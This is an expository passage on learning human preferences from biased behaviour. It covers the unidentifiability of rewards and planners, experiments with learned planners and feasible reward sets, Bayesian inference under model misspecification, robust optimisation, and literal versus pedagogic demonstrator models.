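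Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Measuring simplicity by running time does not penalise the planner that ignores its reward, because that planner only has to run the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the three degenerate pairs, but a learner can then choose a planner that ignores the reward in some states and a reward that favours the observed action in the rest.

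### Assumptions that break the tie

A learner therefore needs assumptions about what counts as a want or a bias, and it cannot deduce these from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions. People often agree about each other's wants, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

The natural assumption is that people are fairly good at getting what they want. This excludes the walker who minimises his reward, but not every degenerate pair of planner and reward. Any behaviour is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere, or if the person is rewarded only for doing what he does. The assumption therefore has to cover how well the planner would do with other rewards. A planner that ignores its reward, or looks only one step ahead, does badly with most of them.

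Rewards that the learner already knows provide a stronger test. Suppose the town puts money at the end of one road and nothing at the end of the other, and the walker follows the money. If the learner assumes that he wants money, it can rule out that he is minimising reward on this task. A planner that maximises reward when money is at stake and minimises it otherwise would still fit, but it must also specify when to switch, so simplicity now favours the explanation that he always pursues what he wants. Reddy and colleagues similarly used known rewards to learn people's false beliefs about dynamics. Observing the same planner on many tasks does not help if none of the rewards are known, because a minimiser with the opposite rewards would fit every task too.

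Asking people what they want doesn't remove the need for normative assumptions because, as Armstrong (2020) points out in *Learning human preferences*, speech is also behaviour. Without such assumptions, a learner can treat "I prefer the far prize" as one more action to explain, much as a listener may treat a dishonest politician's speech. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples, such as "this is a case of anchoring, and anchoring is a bias", are enough to give the learner a rough idea of what a bias is. It can then use what people have written on the subject, from psychology papers to novels.

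In his pessimistic scenario, the examples do not generalise, because some biases resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases. Anchoring is formally similar to a taste, and the moral preference for purity reuses part of disgust. The learner would make large mistakes wherever it had no labels. Language models can now label many examples, but their labels derive from human judgements and would reflect the disagreements between people.

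A comment on Armstrong's essay suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, someone with a gym membership might reach the door and go home, although the day before they would have approved of exercising. If the action and the approval come from the same wants, the difference must come from bias. The learner still has to decide which of the two is biased, and people may approve of things to look good.

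Knowing how a person reached a decision can sometimes help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice in a poker game with a hand that only one unlikely holding could beat. Her opponent Bob has been playing very confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and expect to win because of the cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because of his confidence. The two rewards are exact opposites. If her decision procedure calculates the odds from the cards and calls when she is likely to win, the first explanation is right. But this works only if the parts of the procedure mean what they seem to mean, which is much harder to establish for a brain than for a labelled program.

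### A learned planner in simulated mazes

Shah and colleagues tested two of these assumptions, known rewards and a near-optimal planner. They used a neural network as the planner. It takes a map and a reward, repeats an approximate calculation of action values ten times, and outputs a policy. Gradient descent, the standard way of training networks, can then fit the planner to known rewards, fit the rewards to a known planner, or adjust both together.

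The demonstrators moved through random 14-by-14 mazes in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One demonstrator was optimal. Two discounted hyperbolically, one naively and one anticipating how its preferences would change, and another planned only a few steps ahead. An overconfident demonstrator thought its moves were more reliable than they were, and an underconfident one thought they were less reliable. Six more demonstrators were versions of these with Boltzmann noise added. The learner received 8,000 complete policies from one demonstrator at a time.

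In one setting, the learner was given the rewards behind 7,000 of the policies, learned the planner from them and inferred the rewards behind the other 1,000. In the other, it was given no rewards, and it first trained the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusted planner and rewards together. For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained networks to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann agent without adjusting them further. The scores below are the true reward that an assistant earns by planning perfectly with the inferred reward, as a share of the maximum, averaged over each group of demonstrators.

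| Learner's model of the demonstrator | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, optimal behaviour assumed | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, Boltzmann behaviour assumed | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, learned with some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, learned from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network, learned from a random start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
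| Exact calculation, near-optimal behaviour assumed | 96% | 48% | 72% |

On average, learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions. But for the six demonstrators without noise, it did no better than assuming optimality, although five of them were biased. Shah and colleagues suspect this is because a biased demonstrator usually still reaches the best square, and an assistant that knows the best square can go there and stay. If so, the mazes were a lenient test of whether the learner had learned the biases.

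Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the bias is small compared with the loss from replacing an exact calculation with a network. Their results support this only when there is no noise. Without noise, the exact calculation scored 96 per cent and the networks 87, even though the exact calculation ignored the biases. When the demonstrator's only flaw was Boltzmann noise, the exact calculation scored 9 per cent and the networks 91. An exact calculation that allowed for noise might have beaten both, but the comparison does not include one.

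The learner that started from random weights shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls but kept the rewards, it correctly predicted 72 per cent of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 60 to 64 per cent for the other networks. But the reward it had inferred was worthless. That reward's score was the same for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the planner alone accounted for all their behaviour. The exact calculation predicted only 26 per cent of the same actions, partly because several actions are often equally good, yet its reward earned 98 per cent of the maximum. Accurate predictions therefore do not show that a learner has inferred the right reward, and inaccurate ones do not show that it has inferred the wrong one.

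This also limits what larger models of human behaviour can achieve by themselves. A network or language model trained on millions of human choices may predict people very well, but Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies even to a learner that predicts them perfectly.

The experiment also made learning easier than it would be with real people. No person will provide 8,000 complete policies, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks, whereas each simulated demonstrator planned the same way in every task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that earlier methods that learn people's failings, including those of Reddy and colleagues, assume that the person's policy does not change over time. This assumption fails when someone is getting better at a task.

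Shah and colleagues recommend a middle ground between learning everything and assuming one bias. Kim and colleagues' state-dependent foresight is one example, because it attributes any change in behaviour that the shared reward cannot explain to a change in foresight. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) similarly focuses on biases in what people attend to. It notes that plain imitation works when data are abundant and new situations resemble the old ones.

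### What economists assume in order to separate wants from beliefs

Economists who estimate dynamic discrete choice models also want to know more than they can observe. In Rawat and Rust's example with 10 states and 3 actions, the unknowns are 1 discount factor, 30 rewards and 270 free probabilities in the person's beliefs about where actions lead, but behaviour provides only 20 numbers for estimating them.

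Economists usually close the gap with assumptions. They take the discount factor as known and assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the true dynamics, which researchers can estimate from data. They also fix the reward of one reference action in each state. Together, these assumptions leave 20 rewards to infer from 20 numbers.

The last assumption is sometimes easy to defend. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read serialised fiction one episode at a time. The researchers assumed that readers who give up the story get a reward of 0 then and afterwards, which let them separate the pleasure of reading an episode from the wish to find out what happens next.

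The assumption of rational expectations is harder to defend, since a walker who wrongly fears floods violates it. Researchers can drop it if they know the reward. In a study of professional tennis, Axel Anderson and colleagues assumed that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could then infer from the direction of the serves what the players believed about their chances, and they attributed the players' mistakes to distorted beliefs. A server who was also protecting a sore shoulder would wrongly appear to hold false beliefs.

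Another approach uses something that changes a person's beliefs but not their rewards. Suppose a gauge at the fork shows the height of the river. When it reads "dry", the walker is certain that the far road is open, and he takes it 81 per cent of the time. When it reads "flood", he is certain that he cannot reach the far prize, and he takes the far road only 27 per cent of the time, by mistake. If β is 1, we can infer from the log odds on flood days that the near prize is worth about 1, and then from those on dry days that the far prize is worth about 2.4. On days with a middling reading he goes far 43 per cent of the time, so he must think he has about a 30 per cent chance of getting through. The inference fails if the gauge reading also affects what he wants, for instance because he hates wet feet.

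*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports a general proof of this kind for competing firms. Researchers can recover both a firm's beliefs and its payoffs if they have a variable with the right properties and reliable estimates of the firm's beliefs at two of that variable's values. In an application to Burger King, the researchers found significant evidence that the company's beliefs were biased. When they assumed unbiased beliefs, they substantially underestimated the effect of competition.

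The same survey describes a result by An, Hu and Xiao for decisions with a fixed end date. If the payoffs and the person's beliefs about where actions lead stay the same over time, those beliefs can be recovered, because changes in the person's choices as the end approaches provide the missing information.

Beliefs may also be wrong because finding out the truth takes effort. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) studies people who decide how much information to gather before they choose. In its basic case, which leaves out unobserved differences between people, an observer can recover part of the payoff and the cost of information under weak assumptions, even if people's initial beliefs are wrong and the observer does not know them. Without knowing those beliefs, the observer can recover only certain features of the rest of the payoff. An observer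 who knows the whole payoff and the cost of information can also recover the initial beliefs from people's choices.

Economists can test a set of assumptions by changing the environment and checking whether the model still predicts behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite work in which a model fitted only to the control group of a field experiment accurately predicted how the treatment group would respond. Such a test can reveal a wrong discount factor or a false anchor. It cannot distinguish a walker who minimises prizes of −1 and −3 from one who maximises prizes of 1 and 3, because both respond to every change in the same way. Economists rule out the minimiser by assuming from the start that people maximise.

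## Hedging across several models of the human

A learner that cannot tell which model of the walker is right can keep several. Suppose an optimal walker takes the near road, worth 1. The learner considers two values for the far prize, 0.5 and 3, and two kinds of walker, far-sighted (γ = 0.95) and short-sighted (γ = 0.7), and gives all four combinations equal probability. Only a far-sighted walker who values the prize at 3 would have taken the far road, so his choice rules out that combination and leaves the other three equally likely. The probability that the prize is worth 3 drops from a half to a third.

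An assistant that discounts at 0.95 now has to pick a road for the walker. The far road is worth 0.41 if the prize is worth 0.5 and 2.44 if the prize is worth 3, for an expected value of 1.09. An assistant that maximises expected value therefore picks the far road. One that guards against the worst case picks the near road, because the far road may bring only 0.41. One that is sure the walker is far-sighted also picks the near road, because it concludes that the prize is worth 0.5.

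If the prize is worth 3, taking the near road loses 1.44, and if it is worth 0.5, taking the far road loses 0.59. These losses assume that the assistant should serve the walker's patient interests. If the assistant discounted the future as he does, the near road would be best under all three remaining combinations, so it would have no reason to hedge.

### A posterior over rewards and models together

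The one-third figure comes from applying Bayes' rule jointly to the reward and the behavioural model, as Evans and colleagues did for tastes, beliefs and types of discounting. A learner that fixed γ at 0.95 would have assigned the higher prize zero probability.

The joint posterior depends heavily on the prior. If the learner's prior probability that the walker is short-sighted is q, the probability of the higher prize after the near choice is q/(1 + q), and the assistant goes far only if q is above about 41 per cent. More walks at the same fork would not help, but one walk after the town shortens the far road to two steps would reveal the prize's value, since only the short-sighted walker who values the prize at 3 would then go far. An assistant that knew this value would earn 1.48 on average at the original fork instead of 1.09. The hedge therefore needs data from a second environment,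 and the assistant loses 0.39 per walk on average until the data arrive.

The number of candidates also grows quickly. Merker and colleagues compare every possible set of neglected features, which gives 16 hypotheses for four features and 256 for eight. This is partly why they first use a language model to shorten the list. A longer list is also more likely to contain several candidates that explain the same behaviour, so the learner needs more varied data to tell them apart.

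### When no candidate is right

Bayes' rule compares the candidates only with one another. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits Berk (1966) as the first to work out what happens when none of them matches the true behaviour. With each observation, the log odds between two candidates shift, on average, by the difference between their KL divergences from the true behaviour, in favour of the one with the smaller divergence. The posterior therefore settles on the candidate with the smallest divergence, however large that divergence is. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the example of somebody who considers only A and B when the truth is C and becomes certain of whichever is closer to C.

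Suppose the learner uses the same four candidates but with Boltzmann noise at β = 1. A short-sighted walker then goes near 71 per cent of the time if the prize is worth 0.5 and 57 per cent if it is worth 3. For the same two values, a far-sighted walker goes near 64 and 19 per cent of the time. The real walker is far-sighted and values the prize at 3, but he has never noticed the turning, so he goes near on all 20 walks. The learner becomes 99 per cent sure that the prize is worth 0.5. The assistant that maximises expected value and the one that guards against the worst case now both go near, and each loses 1.44 a walk.

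The closest candidate can also have the right reward by luck. The walker who fears floods values the prize at 3, and at this fork he behaves almost exactly like the short-sighted candidate who also values it at 3. The posterior converges on that candidate, so the learner infers the right prize value but wrongly attributes the walker's choices to short-sightedness. It takes about 360 walks for the posterior to favour this candidate by 100 to 1 over its nearest rival with the lower prize value.

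A learner can become certain of one candidate even when no candidate is closer to the truth than the others. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a model that allows only the probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 when the true probability is 0.5. Suppose the diner has no preference between tea and coffee, but the learner considers only that she picks tea 80 per cent of the time or 20 per cent. Each tea multiplies the odds in favour of 80 per cent by 4, and each coffee divides them by 4. After 100 drinks, there is a 62 per cent chance that the odds favour one of the two false candidates by at least 4,000 to 1.

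Berk's result extends beyond short lists of candidates. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves a version for models with infinitely many parameters, although Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples where the posterior settles on the closest candidate only under further conditions. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) covers learners whose own actions affect what they observe, where the closest candidate depends on those actions. The walker who fears floods looks short-sighted at the original fork but far-sighted on a short road that he trusts, so an assistant that decides which road to watch influences which model it comes to believe.

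Adding parameters to a model of human behaviour does not guarantee that it can describe how a person actually behaves. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* fits a model to 100 trajectories from a simulated driver with limited attention. Even with the reward, noise level, rate of random choices and discount factor all fitted at once, the model could not capture the driver's behaviour. The researchers chose the scenario to show that such cases exist, so it does not indicate how common they are.

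### Keeping every reward that a weak assumption allows

A learner can also do without a detailed model of behaviour and assume only a limit on how badly the demonstrator performs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) starts from an upper bound on the reward that each demonstrator loses by behaving suboptimally. The learner keeps every reward function under which each demonstrator's loss stays within the bound. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this feasible reward set but never enlarge it. The learner doesn't need to know whether a loss comes from noise, impatience or a false belief, because the bound applies in each case.

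The guarantee requires bounds loose enough to keep the true reward in the set. At the fork, suppose the learner models the walker with γ = 0.95 and assumes that he loses at most 0.5 by going near. The far road is then worth at most 1.5 and the prize at most 1.84. But a short-sighted walker who values the prize at 3 loses 1.44 by going near, so the set excludes his true reward. A bound of 1.5 allows any prize up to 3.07, which includes the true value but also many wrong ones. When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues tune them, starting loose and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data. They name this as a limitation.

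The learner must still pick a reward from the set, which always includes a constant reward that ranks no behaviour above any other. Kim and colleagues choose the reward that most separates the average demonstrator from a baseline policy assumed to be much worse, such as random behaviour. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) proposes the centre of the set instead. The centre depends on which rewards the learner initially allowed. If the prize can be anything from 0 to 3.07, the centre is 1.53, the far road is worth 1.25 and the assistant takes the far road. If the prize can be as low as −3, the centre is close to 0 and the assistant takes the near road.

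Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden portals that shorten the way to a goal. Demonstrators who did not know about a portal walked as if it were not there. In one case, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, and in the other, each knew a single different portal. The comparison method pooled all the demonstrations and fitted the maximal causal entropy model with a fixed noise level. The figures are the loss of the truly optimal policy under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 maps, where 0 is perfect.

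| Demonstrators | Learner | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal | Entropy model | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a different portal | Entropy model | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second case is more impressive because the method recovered a nearly correct reward even though no demonstrator was close to optimal. This worked because each demonstrator had different gaps in knowledge. If all 20 had missed the same portals, the extra demonstrations would have given the learner no new information, as with walkers who all share one habit.

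In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a small language model on arithmetic tasks, with five demonstrators who could each use one of five tools. The learned score ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for the entropy model. A constant score would get 50 per cent. The researchers chose the demonstrators' errors in both experiments, and with people, setting the bounds is likely to be the difficult step.

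### Guarding against the bad cases

An assistant with a good posterior still has to decide how to act on it. One long-standing approach is to plan for the worst reward that fits the data. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite a 2007 result by Umar Syed and Robert Schapire, who treated the problem as a game and showed that the resulting policy may outperform the demonstrator. This approach can also be very cautious. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) gives the example of a robot that avoids a new patch of red flooring because it could be lava.

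Their own method maximises a weighted sum,

λ × (average return) + (1 − λ) × (average return in the worst cases),

where the return is a policy's expected total reward and both averages run over a posterior on the reward. The second term is the conditional value at risk, a measure from finance. With α = 0.95 it averages the return over the worst 5 per cent of the posterior. The weight λ (lambda) sets the caution. At λ = 1 the assistant maximises expected value, and at λ = 0 it considers only the bad cases.

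At the fork, the far road has an average value of 1.09 and a worst-case value of 0.41, while the near road is worth 1 either way. The assistant therefore goes far only if λ is above 0.87. With a lower λ, it gives up 0.09 per walk on average to avoid a possible loss of 0.59. But an assistant that minimises its largest loss relative to the better road would go far, because going near can lose 1.44 and going far can lose only 0.59. Guarding against the worst case can therefore favour either road, depending on whether "worst case" means the lowest return or the largest loss relative to the better road.

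Brown and colleagues tried their method on a factory machine that ages through four states. In each state the operator can replace parts at a fairly predictable cost or do nothing, which is cheap on average but occasionally very expensive. They drew 2,000 possible rewards and set α to 0.99. At λ = 1 the best policy never repaired the machine. At λ = 0 the best policy sometimes repaired the machine in the two middle states and always repaired it in the last. Policies for values of λ in between were much safer in the bad cases, with a slightly lower average return.

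In a second test, the learner saw one demonstration in a grid of white and red squares. The demonstrator kept to white squares but never visited the top right corner, where the shortest way out crosses red ones. With λ = 1, the learner took this shortcut. With λ = 0, it still crossed one red square, because white squares might carry a penalty too, which would add up over a long detour.

A variant measures each policy's return minus the demonstrator's return under the same reward. Copying the demonstrator then scores 0 whatever the true reward is, so imitation becomes a safe baseline. With a small λ, this version avoided the red squares altogether. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) describes the general effect, in which the assistant imitates the demonstrator where the posterior is uncertain and departs from the demonstrator where it is confident.

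The posterior therefore determines when the assistant abandons the safe baseline, and a confidently wrong posterior makes it do so at the wrong time. A wrong posterior can also make caution useless. For example, after 20 walks by the man who never noticed the turning, no setting of λ makes the assistant take the far road.

Brown and colleagues scored every policy on the same 2,000 sampled rewards that their method had used to compute its policy. Their method beat a worst-case planner and an entropy-based method on both the average and the bad cases, which shows that the optimisation works but not that the posterior was right. The posterior came from a Boltzmann model with β = 10. With a much larger β, the policy at λ = 0 copied all of the demonstrator's actions. They state that the method does not guarantee safety. It hedges only over rewards, while the robust algorithm of Viano and colleagues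 hedges over dynamics.

### Noticing that no model fits

A learner can also check whether any candidate explains the behaviour well. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) measure this with β, which their robot infers together with the reward weights. The weights are scaled to length 1 so that β values are comparable. If some reward explains what the person does, the best β for that reward is high. If the person cares about something the robot doesn't represent, their behaviour looks random under every reward, and β is always low. The robot can then stop and ask, or discard the input. At β = 0 every reward predicts the same behaviour, so the posterior equals the prior.

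Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's model had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the correct reward. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a feature the model lacked, the posterior spread over all rewards at the lowest β.

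The check failed when the unknown feature was correlated with a known one. From a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot confidently inferred that the person cared about the laptop. The check can also fail when the robot's model includes the correct reward. People asked to keep the cup near the table lowered it gradually instead of at once, so a single demonstration fitted the correct reward poorly, and the robot needed all 12 demonstrations to identify it.

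Twelve more people then corrected a moving arm by pushing it. The robot quickly estimated β by comparing the force each person used with the smallest force that would have had the same effect on the features it knew. In half the tasks, the person was correcting something outside those features, such as the angle of the cup. In those tasks, the robot that estimated β had significantly lower regret than one that always trusted the corrections. In the other tasks, where the robot's model was right, there was no detectable difference. Estimating β did not teach the robot about the angle of the cup, so it still didn't do what the person wanted.

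Some errors in the model of the human don't show up as a poor fit. The walker who never noticed the turning goes near every time, which a prize of 0.5 and a high β explain perfectly. With β fixed at 1, the best of the four candidates gives 20 near walks in a row a probability of only about 1 in 1,000, so the learner could detect the problem. With β free, the learner loses that evidence, although its false certainty also shrinks: at β = 10, the probability that the prize is worth 3 is 14 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

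Other diagnostics test for specific causes of a bad fit. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) considers records that omit something the demonstrator saw, such as a doctor's view of the patient, and calculates the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the demonstrator's actions look optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives a more general test, a set of conditions that hold exactly when some reward and some cost of gathering information could explain a person's choices. If the conditions fail, no reward of that kind is right, but many wrong rewards may still fit when the conditions hold.

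### Choosing a default by the cost of its errors

A designer often has to fix one model anyway, because there is too little data or the computation is too heavy, and can then compare how much each default loses when it is wrong. At the fork, an assistant that assumes far-sightedness goes near after seeing the near choice, and loses 1.44 if the walker is short-sighted and values the prize at 3. An assistant that assumes short-sightedness still considers both prize values equally likely, goes far, and loses 0.59 if the prize is worth 0.5. Assuming short-sightedness is the less harmful mistake unless the lower value is much more likely.

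Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask this question about teaching. A literal demonstrator pursues the reward, while a pedagogic one chooses behaviour that will inform the learner. Suppose a person can walk on the grass or the pavement, and both are equally good if the grass is allowed. In that case, a literal person uses the pavement half the time, but a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. A learner that expects teaching therefore becomes certain that the grass is forbidden when it sees someone use the pavement. If the person is literal and the grass is allowed, the learner makes this mistake half the time. A learner that expects literal behaviour concludes only that the grass is forbidden with two-thirds probability. If the person is pedagogic, that inference is too weak but in the right direction.

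Milli and Dragan prove a ranking for any task in which person and learner share a payoff, in two steps. The learner always gives the best response to the person it assumes. The pedagogic person does at least as well with the literal learner as the literal person does. It follows that

pedagogic pair ≥ literal learner with pedagogic person ≥ literal pair ≥ pedagogic learner with literal person.

The lowest payoff a literal learner can get is therefore at least as high as the lowest a pedagogic one can get. This worst-case argument does not show which default loses less when it is wrong about the human. Payoffs of 95, 60, 60 and 55 would satisfy the theorem, yet a literal learner would lose 35 points with pedagogic people, while a pedagogic learner would lose only 5 with literal ones.

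The evidence from people favours the literal default more strongly than the theorem does. Milli and Dragan used recordings of 60 people moving through grids with three colours of tile, each colour either safe or penalised, giving eight possible rewards. Some participants played only for points, while others knew that a learner would watch them and that its points would add to their bonus. The pedagogic learner did significantly worse with literal people than the literal learner did with pedagogic people. Even with people who were trying to teach, the pedagogic learner was slightly less accurate than the literal one, though the difference was not statistically significant.

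Part of the reason is that people varied, and the pedagogic model fit only 70 per cent of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell to 90 per cent and the literal learner's hardly changed. The pedagogic learner would still have been ahead at 90 per cent, so the teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody identified.

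Hedging with a half-and-half mixture of the two models did not make the pedagogic learner any better at inferring the reward, even though the mixture predicted the teachers' behaviour far better than either model alone. Milli and Dragan prove that a better predictor can be worse for inference. In their example, one model makes nine observations four times as probable as another does. Yet when the objectives are inferred from those observations, the better predictor gives the nine true objectives a probability of 12.5 per cent, while the poorer predictor gives them 14.8 per cent. A designer who picks the default model that best predicts behaviour may therefore pick one that infers the reward less accurately.
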